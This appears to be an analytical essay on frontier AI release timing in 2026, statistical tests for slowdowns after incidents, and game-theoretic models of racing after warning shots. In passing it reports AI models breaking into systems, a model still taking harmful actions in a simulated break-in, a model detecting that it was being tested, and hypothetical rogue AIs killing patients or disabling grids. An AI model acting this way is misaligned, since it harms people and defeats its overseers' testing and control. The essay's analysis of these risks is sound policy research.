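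| Anthropic, other | Sonnet 5 (30 June) | Opus 5 (24 July); Opus 5.5 (22 September); Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 (by 9 November) |
| Google, top | None | Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon (October to 18 November) |
| Google, other | Gemini 3.5 Flash (19 May) | Gemini 3.7 Flash (13 August); Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 September) |

Dates up to mid-August come from Epoch AI. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) confirms the date of Opus 5.5. The range for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines*, which described the model as still expected in the week of 9 November, and Amar Ujala, which listed it as released by the 18th.

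If every model in the table is counted, all three companies sped up their releases. OpenAI went from 4 models to 7, Anthropic from 4 to 6 and Google from 1 to 6. In the top tier alone, OpenAI stayed at 2, Anthropic fell from 3 to 2, and Google went from none to 4, all in a new generation.

Anthropic's figures diverge because it introduced a second line of large models. Opus was its best public model until June, when Fable overtook it, but Anthropic kept updating Opus. The four most recent gaps between Opus models were 70, 42, 57 and 60 days, and the first two gaps between Fable models were 84 and 69 days. Anthropic's average gap fell to 26 days in the second half of the year largely because it was updating two lines at once, which is the same composition effect within a single company.

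The 84 days between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which include the summer's training pause, are the longest wait for a new top model in Anthropic's 2026 record. The pause may not fully explain the wait, because half of the 84 days had passed before 21 July, and for 19 of them the US government's order kept Fable 5 off the market. Fable 5 had also followed Opus 4.8 by only 12 days, so the next launch was likely to take longer.

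The counts look more like a slowdown when the windows are shorter. With 90 days on each side, OpenAI's top launches fall from 2 to 1, and so do Anthropic's. OpenAI's earlier total includes GPT-5.5, which falls inside the window by one day. If OpenAI had launched it two days sooner, OpenAI's count would have been 1 in each window.

The season may also matter. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026) relays a CNBC interview in which Altman said that everyone was speeding up and attributed part of the September rush to people returning from their summer holidays. A comparison with the same 120 days of 2025 is one way to allow for this. In that period, OpenAI launched two top models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and Anthropic launched two, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Each company also launched two in the 2026 period. Both had been launching top models faster in the spring, so someone who expected the long-run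 acceleration to continue could fairly call this a slowdown.

Google is a poor control group. It is not known to have paused anything over its own models' break-ins, yet it went at least 230 days without a new top-tier model, from Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February to Gemini 4 Argon in October, far longer than any gap at OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026. According to 新智元, Google began pretraining Gemini 4 in July, and outsiders expected the model around the end of the year. The burst of launches in autumn reflects Google's training cycle. Google also improved its cheaper tier during the gap, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored higher than 3.1 Pro on Epoch AI's index.

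### What chance alone would produce

With so few launches, some windows will look slow for no reason. A Poisson model gives a rough idea of how often. It treats launches as events that arrive at a steady average rate, with each arrival independent of the last. If a window contains λ launches on average, the probability of exactly *k* launches is:

P(*k*) = λ^*k* × e^(−λ) ÷ *k*!

Segreto's figure of 35 days for OpenAI implies an average of about 2.6 launches (90 ÷ 35) in a 90-day window. The chance of no launches is 7.6%, and the chance of exactly one is 19.7%. A company that had not slowed down would therefore still launch one model or none in 27% of such windows.

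If OpenAI's launch rate had halved, the chance of seeing one launch or none would rise to 63%. That is only a little over twice the chance with no slowdown, so such a window is weak evidence either way. Even a window with no launches would not pass the usual statistical test, which requires a result that would occur less than 5% of the time if the launch rate had not changed. Passing would take 105 days without a launch. Detecting a halved rate about four times in five would require a period in which OpenAI would normally launch about 20 models, which is nearly two years at one every 35 days.

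Real release schedules are more regular than this. A company is unlikely to launch two flagship models a week apart, because staff need time to train, test and package the second. If a company launched exactly every 35 days, every 90-day window would contain two or three launches, so a window with only one would mean that a launch had been delayed.

OpenAI falls somewhere between. The six gaps between its main models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 were 97, 29, 56, 28, 49 and 77 days. They average 56 days with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 27. Under the Poisson model, the standard deviation would be about as large as the average, so OpenAI's schedule was roughly half as irregular as the model assumes. Replacing the Poisson gaps with gaps of that regularity changes the result considerably:

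| Average gap | Chance of one launch or none in 90 days, Poisson | Same, with gaps about as regular as OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|
| 35 days (Segreto) | 27% | 10% |
| 51 days (top models only) | 48% | 38% |

OpenAI launched one top model in the 90 days after the disclosure. The lower row is the fair comparison because it excludes cheaper models, as this count does. Compared with that row, one launch is not unusual.

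Combining companies makes a slowdown only slightly easier to detect. OpenAI and Anthropic together launched four top models in the 120 days after 21 July, compared with about five expected at their early-2026 rates. The Poisson model gives four or fewer launches about 40% of the time even without a slowdown.

### How long a delay would stand out

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra 56 days after the general release of GPT-5.6, which is exactly the average of the previous six gaps. The company has said that it delayed Astra, but the delay is not visible in the interval. If the break-in added between zero and two weeks, as the order of events suggests, the gap without it would have been 42 to 56 days, which is also ordinary.

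The intervals make a very long delay to Astra unlikely. The break-in could have delayed the release by at most 46 days, counting from OpenAI's security alert. Without a delay that long, the gap before Astra would have been 10 days instead of 56, and the shortest gap in the series was 28. Unless OpenAI had been heading for an unusually quick launch, the total delay from all causes was probably under about four weeks. Measuring from the June preview raises that limit to about six weeks.

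The gap between releases wasn't unusually long when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra either. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 67 to 76 days after GPT-6 Astra, which is no longer than the 77-day gap before GPT-5.6, when it hadn't cancelled a model.

A fixed delay added to every release would barely affect the intervals between releases, however many launches there were. Suppose that after an incident a company adds two weeks of testing before every release. Every model from then on would come out two weeks later than it otherwise would have, but only the first interval would be longer. OpenAI's promise in 2025 to let bad behaviour block a launch could have had this effect.

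In 2026 no gap between top models at OpenAI or Anthropic exceeded 84 days, so neither company went three months without releasing one. A six-month pause like the one the open letter demanded in 2023 would be obvious in these data, but the companies' actual pauses of two weeks to several weeks would not be.

### Progress between releases

Launch dates are also an imperfect guide to how fast models improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that more frequent releases can look like faster progress. If models improve steadily, a company that launches monthly will appear to be ahead of one that launches twice a year because its newest public model is more recent. Epoch AI corrected for this in one version of its analysis by drawing a line between each record-setting model and the next, and still found that progress had sped up after the first reasoning models appeared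 in 2024.

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines scores from many benchmarks, and releasing cheap variants of a model cannot inflate it. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and no model on Epoch AI's list had beaten it by 13 August. Those 65 days were the longest wait for a new record since March 2025. By then the best score was two points below the trend, or about seven weeks of progress.

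But the wait began six weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, and the shortfall was not unusual. The best score was also about two points below the trend in early February 2026, and 3.7 points below it just before Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, when no lab is known to have paused training. Scores are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5, launched on 24 July, scored within a point of Fable 5, a difference well inside the margin of error. Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record on 13 August extended to 3.2 points below the trend, so a setback of up to about 12 weeks could look like normal variation.

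From 12 August to 29 October 2026, evaluators from METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that, since October 2025, the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

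METR allowed for a wider range than that interval, saying it would not be surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives some of the reasons. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, where models may improve faster than on other tasks, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to rely on the evaluators' judgement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

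METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* notes that METR was unsure of that figure.

The acceleration is much less clear from the models Anthropic has sold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate. The unreleased models rule out that reading. Adding recent ones raised the estimate from 1.7, which Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5, to METR's 1.9. A developer's releases can therefore slow while its progress speeds up, and customers would not see the difference until later.

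One of the unreleased models finished training in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October, so at least some large training runs continued through the summer's partial pause or soon after it.

METR's estimate can't show that the pause didn't slow progress, because it averages over a whole year. Suppose Anthropic had made no progress for four of the 52 weeks. To average 1.9 times the old rate over the year, it would have needed to progress at about 2.06 times that rate in the other 48. That difference is small compared with the estimate's uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8, so the estimate couldn't have detected even a complete four-week halt.

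## Competitive pressure and how future warning shots would be absorbed

Release dates can't show whether a pause of a few weeks slowed a developer down, and they are an even poorer guide to what would happen after an incident much worse than the Hugging Face break-in. Theorists disagree about whether a limited disaster would make AI developers cooperate, make them race harder, or change very little. The events of 2026 are the first serious test of these predictions, though a mild one, because no incident since 2023 has killed large numbers of people.

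### The hope that a limited disaster would bring cooperation

The newsletter The Option Space gives the example of a rogue AI system that shuts down electricity grids in several countries for a week before anyone contains it. Many experts in AI governance expect an event like this to make the danger concrete and give policymakers a shared sense of urgency that would overcome the political obstacles to acting together.

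Later writers have credited this view to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but his own version was more guarded. *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019) describes AI systems that occasionally fail badly, such as an automated company that disappears with its customers' money. He thought people would broadly understand the danger but struggle to say how large it was, and precautions might be expensive. The world might therefore fail to respond "until we have a clear warning shot". That makes a warning necessary for a response, but not sufficient. He added that if people were good at stopping small failures early, they might never get a medium-sized warning.

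Christiano also expected any state that slowed down to fall behind economically and militarily. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, by November 2026 Christiano thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and he wanted a pause until alignment and security were much better.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in research published by the RAND Corporation, offer a formal version of the hopeful view. They modelled two players who can each develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do all human intellectual work) either safely or fast. If each player would lose more from a disaster than it would gain by being first, mutual restraint becomes stable because neither benefits from breaking it. In this model, a warning that raises both players' estimates of that loss can turn a race into cooperation.

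### Why people might explain a warning away

After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the writer Gwern argued that people have to infer that an incident is a warning shot rather than observe it directly. A reader comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes him. By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so anyone who doubts the danger can call it a minor bug. An AI's first attempts at deception would probably look clumsy, even funny. Engineers would patch them, the public would get used to them, and each harmless outcome would make earlier worries look overblown.

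Holly Elmore, who wrote the post, imagines an AI system in charge of intensive-care machines that kills thousands of patients because it calculates that this would reduce costs and suffering. Hospitals first blame power cuts and bad software updates. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and the rest disagree about what it means. Elmore concludes that campaigners have to explain the danger before a disaster, or people won't recognise the disaster as a warning.

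*Warning shots for AI existential risk* adds that people may understand a disaster and still misdirect their response. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have since done surprisingly little to prevent another pandemic. If AI helped someone create a pathogen, investigators might never prove it, and the public might want more AI for finding vaccines. Cyberattacks could also increase demand for AI, because the obvious response is to buy it for defence. Anthropic argued for using AI in defence when it disclosed the espionage campaign in 2025.

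One commenter on Elmore's post sees a different use for accidents, which is learning from them. Aircraft investigators study crashes because real failures reveal details that nobody could have worked out in advance, and the same may be true of AI failures.

Microsoft responded to the Bing incident by capping conversations, and GPT-4 came out 25 days later, which fits Gwern's prediction well. The response to the Hugging Face break-in fits it badly. People could easily have dismissed the break-in because it seriously hurt nobody, but Altman told reporters it was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios. OpenAI also built a new test from it, as the commenter would have hoped. Still, the people who took it most seriously already worried about losing control of AI, as Elmore would expect.

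### A race in which the size of the disaster cancels out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance academic David Tan gives a mathematical reason why even a well-understood warning might change nothing. Two players are racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader, and the other becomes the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

- *V*, the value of a working AGI
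- *S*, the share of that value that goes to the follower
- *π*, the probability that the AGI is aligned
- *D*, the cost to each player if it is not
- *I*, the leader's cost of deploying it

leader's payoff = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower's payoff = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines because a misaligned AGI harms everyone, including the player that held back. A player deploys once leading pays better than following. If we set the two payoffs equal, the disaster term cancels, leaving a threshold for *V*:

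racing threshold = *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*)*π*)

*D* does not appear in it, so a bigger disaster does not make either player wait. A developer with no rival would compare deploying with doing nothing, and would want a payoff above zero. Its threshold does depend on *D*:

break-even threshold = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) ÷ ((1 − *S*)*π*)

Suppose AGI is worth 30, deploying it costs 10, the chance of alignment is 80%, and the winner takes everything, so *S* is zero. A warning then leads both players to raise their estimate of the loss from a disaster from 100 to 200.

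| | Before the warning (*D* = 100) | After the warning (*D* = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from deploying first | 24 − 20 − 10 = −6 | 24 − 40 − 10 = −26 |
| Payoff if the rival deploys first | −20 | −40 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 14 | 14 |
| Racing threshold | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Break-even threshold | 37.5 | 62.5 |

Both players expect to lose by deploying, and both would get zero if neither deployed. But each expects the other to deploy, so each prefers deploying, at −6, to holding back, at −20. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". The warning widens it from 12.5–37.5 to 12.5–62.5, so there are more situations in which players race even though both would be better off if neither did.

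In Tan's race, holding back gives no protection, whereas a country that doesn't launch its nuclear missiles keeps the peace. The damage from a nuclear war is therefore a reason not to launch, and the worse the war would be, the stronger the deterrent.

### How a warning could speed a developer up

The result gets worse if a developer thinks it is more careful than its rival. In that case, letting the rival go first increases the chance of disaster, and the disaster terms no longer cancel. With *S* at zero, the advantage of leading grows by what Tan calls the saviour premium:

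saviour premium = *D* × (own chance of alignment − rival's chance of alignment)

If the developer in the example puts its own chance of alignment at 80% and its rival's at 75%, the premium before the warning is 5, which lowers the developer's racing threshold from 12.5 to 6.25. After the warning, the premium is 10 and the threshold is zero, so the developer would deploy even a worthless AGI to stop its rival from deploying a more dangerous one.

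Anthropic reasoned this way in February 2026 when it weakened its commitment to pause, and Tan finds similar reasoning in Musk's founding of xAI.

Amodei also argues for competing on the basis of what he calls a race to the top, in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits choose the company because of it, and rivals copy the practice to attract staff. But as thezvi points out, a company can set that example from second place, so the argument supports staying competitive much more than it supports being first.

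### What would break the result

Tan's first remedy is a liability that falls only on the developer that deploys. The follower doesn't pay it, so it doesn't cancel out. In the example, a liability of 70 raises the racing threshold to 30, the value of the AGI, so the developer no longer gains by going first. A liability of 200, twice the cost of disaster to each player, would raise the threshold to 62.5, the level that someone who cared about both players equally would choose.

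Developers can't pay damages after human extinction, so Tan proposes that they deposit the money beforehand and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. His formula, however, applies the liability only if the AGI turns out to be misaligned. If developers lost the deposit whenever they deployed without a certificate, as he proposes, a deposit of 14 would be enough in the example.

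The second remedy is to share the prize. If the follower received 40% of its value, the racing threshold would again rise to 62.5, and at 50% there would be no reason to race.

A third is to let each side verify the other's progress. A leader that knows its rival is far behind can wait safely. But verification could also cause a sprint near the end, when the slower player sees that it is about to lose everything, so Tan would combine it with prize-sharing.

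### Where the model fits and where it fails

Tan's model describes a single decisive deployment, and the releases since 2023 were not decisive. OpenAI put a comparable model on general sale 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and both companies went on selling models. The follower's share was large. In Tan's example, a follower's share of 40% is enough to remove the pressure to race, so the model doesn't imply that developers will never delay an ordinary flagship release. It may apply better later, if developers come to believe that the first company to automate AI research will keep its lead permanently.

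Tan also assumes that a warning changes people's estimate of *D*, the harm a disaster would do. The Hugging Face break-in mainly gave evidence about *π*, the chance that a model behaves as intended, which does not cancel because it affects how likely the leader is to win anything. Even so, the developer in the example would keep racing until its estimate of *π* fell from 80% to about 33%, so only a very alarming warning would stop it.

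Real incidents also impose costs on the company involved, even without a liability law. After the break-in, OpenAI had to pay for a long investigation and its rivals didn't. Such costs work like a small version of Tan's liability, and they may be why OpenAI stopped some of its training while Google and Meta are not known to have stopped any.

AI developers have sometimes slowed down alone despite competition. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training without being ordered to, and OpenAI cancelled a flagship. Anthropic then postponed a pretraining run by at least six weeks. In *When AI builds itself*, published that June, Anthropic had said it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one of the rivals would always refuse. By November, Anthropic had gone somewhat further than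 its pledge.

But the pauses were partial and short, and rivals kept releasing models. Competition also affected how much doubt a developer would accept at launch. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), safety testers found that GPT-6 Astra could tell it was being tested around half the time and told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. The record fits a weaker version of the racing theory, in which competition limits how long pauses last but doesn't prevent them.

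### Why a lead buys weeks but perhaps not a year

According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei estimates that the leading American labs are usually only a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A developer can delay a release and still be first only if the delay is shorter than its lead.

Tan assumes that each month of safety research reduces the remaining risk by a constant proportion. In the numerical example, the risk halves every six months, the developer has a rival four months behind, and the other numbers are the same as before the warning.

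| Wait before deploying | Risk of misalignment | Payoff if still first | Still first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | −6 | Yes |
| Six weeks | 17% | −2 | Yes |
| Three months | 14% | +2 | Yes |
| One year | 5% | +13.5 | No |

The developer gains by waiting three months. Waiting a year would be far better if it had no rival, but this rival would deploy first, leaving the developer with the follower's payoff, which is −20 if the rival deploys with a 20% risk. The calculation leaves out lost sales and any work the rival does on safety.

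The voluntary delays of 2026 were all within this range. The longest was Anthropic's four-month hold on Mythos, which probably used up a good part of the company's lead.

If American companies alone slowed down, the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain would probably use up their whole lead over China. He therefore also wanted tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Both measures would lengthen the lead so that developers could spend more of it on safety.

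Developers could instead all stop together, but Anthropic explained in June why it would be hard to verify compliance. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and they use general-purpose equipment. A company that secretly continued could take the lead. An agreement would also need to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it, and who decides.

### Did developers tighten their safety frameworks?

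A developer writes its safety framework before it has a dangerous model ready to sell, so the framework could protect it from competitive pressure later. But the commitments in these frameworks mostly got weaker, whereas one would expect them to get stronger if developers had learned from the incidents.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of seven developers' frameworks. Excluding new commitments, about 75% of the material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The table shows the changes for the five developers whose incidents appear in this history.

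| Developer | Revisions traced | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 |
| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 |

One important loss was a number in a Google DeepMind threshold. The threshold was AI that substantially accelerates research, and the old version gave the example of doubling the 2020 to 2024 rate. The new version refers only to "historical rates", although the company's announcement described its thresholds as sharper. A number would have been useful by October 2026, when METR estimated a nearly twofold speed-up at Anthropic.

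OpenAI's 2025 revision of its safety policy also allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours. This puts something close to the race Tan describes into the policy, though OpenAI is not known to have used the clause.

Zhu compared each revision with the developer's own account of it, where one existed, and found that 64% of material changes were "silent", meaning the account did not properly identify them. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention of the general subject counts as identifying the change. Changes that weakened a commitment were silent more often (70%) than changes that strengthened one (52%). Zhu does not claim that developers hid changes deliberately, since staff may prefer to write about what they have added.

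The count treats every commitment as equally important. It also treats changes that went in both directions as weakenings, although leaving those out only lowers the share to 70%. Anthropic's Claude models coded the changes first and Zhu checked the results, but no other person coded them independently. The largest revisions at OpenAI and Anthropic came before the summer of 2026, so the study can't show whether the break-ins led to stricter rules.

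A weaker framework can still slow a developer down, as OpenAI's did when the company delayed Astra. The main gap is in coordination between companies. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that the frameworks have clear internal triggers but don't prepare developers to respond together, so in a crisis they might be discussing joint action for the first time.

### Four features that would shape the next response

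The past cases give some idea of what to expect from a future warning. The table compares five of them.

| Case | Harm fell on | Fix | Government order? | Longest known stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chat, 2023 | Nobody seriously | Shorter conversations | No | 36 days, one feature |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Users whose data leaked | Notices, forms and an age check | Yes | 29 days, one country |
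| Gemini's images, 2024 | Nobody seriously | New image model | No | 188 days, one feature |
| Fable 5's safeguards, 2026 | Nobody | New classifier | Yes | 19 days, two models |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Other companies and OpenAI | Isolation, monitoring and training | No | At most 40 days, one training run |

**Who is harmed.** More serious harm has not reliably led to longer stops. The longest stop in the table followed Gemini's inaccurate pictures, while Grok's image tool stayed available to paying customers throughout a much worse scandal. No model is known to have been delayed because of Adam Raine's death. The break-in that stopped frontier training, by contrast, had damaged the developer's own systems.

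Politicians would probably respond more to disruption of daily life than to an incident's technical seriousness. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* compares two cases of cyberattack that did not involve AI. In 2021, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut its pipeline. The shutdown led to queues for petrol, panic buying and White House involvement. Attacks on Ukraine's power grid were more sophisticated, but their effects lasted only hours and few people outside the security field remember them. It is a reasonable guess that mass deaths would produce a much stronger reaction, but whether that would delay new models is conjecture.

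Rivals can blame one developer's incident on poor management and carry on, but if all of them have incidents, none can easily claim to be the safe one, which should reduce Tan's saviour premium. Events in the summer of 2026 give this some support. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed Amodei's call to slow down after break-ins by models from several labs. Shared blame made it easier for companies to agree in public, but there is no good evidence that it made them all stop, and Google and Meta announced no pause of their own.

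They may also disagree about what to limit. A few hours after Amodei proposed his waiting period in November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

**Whether developers can patch the cause.** The record supports this feature best. Developers restored products once they had a usable fix, even an incomplete one. For example, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 although it still sometimes took harmful actions in a simulated break-in. This fits the complaint in *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025) that labs retrain a model until its bad behaviour is rare, without finding out what caused it.

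A fault in the product around a model should therefore delay the next flagship little or not at all. A fault in the model's own behaviour could delay it by weeks, since the developer may have to retrain the model. Even the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra delayed an improved Astra by at most eight weeks. No developer has yet faced a dangerous fault that it could not at least partly fix, so any prediction about that case is conjecture.

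Governments can suspend a product within hours, as the United States did with Fable 5. But in both cases in the table where a government ordered a suspension, the product returned within a month and training continued.

Governments may also be unwilling to slow AI development. Alberto reports that in September 2026 President Trump rejected a general slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back. Yet Trump's own administration had issued the order against Fable 5, so a government may be ready to suspend one company's model on security grounds while refusing to slow the whole industry.

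The record suggests that after another contained break-in with a partial fix, the company responsible would pause some of its training for a few weeks while rivals kept releasing models. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that ambiguous events deserve more preparation than they get, and it may be right that such events are more likely than early AI safety writers assumed.

An incident that killed many people, involved every leading lab and had no known fix would be unprecedented. Governments could probably take the labs' products offline within days, but stopping training in several countries would require what *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work on demand. In July 2026, employees of the leading labs were still asking the US government to help develop such tools.
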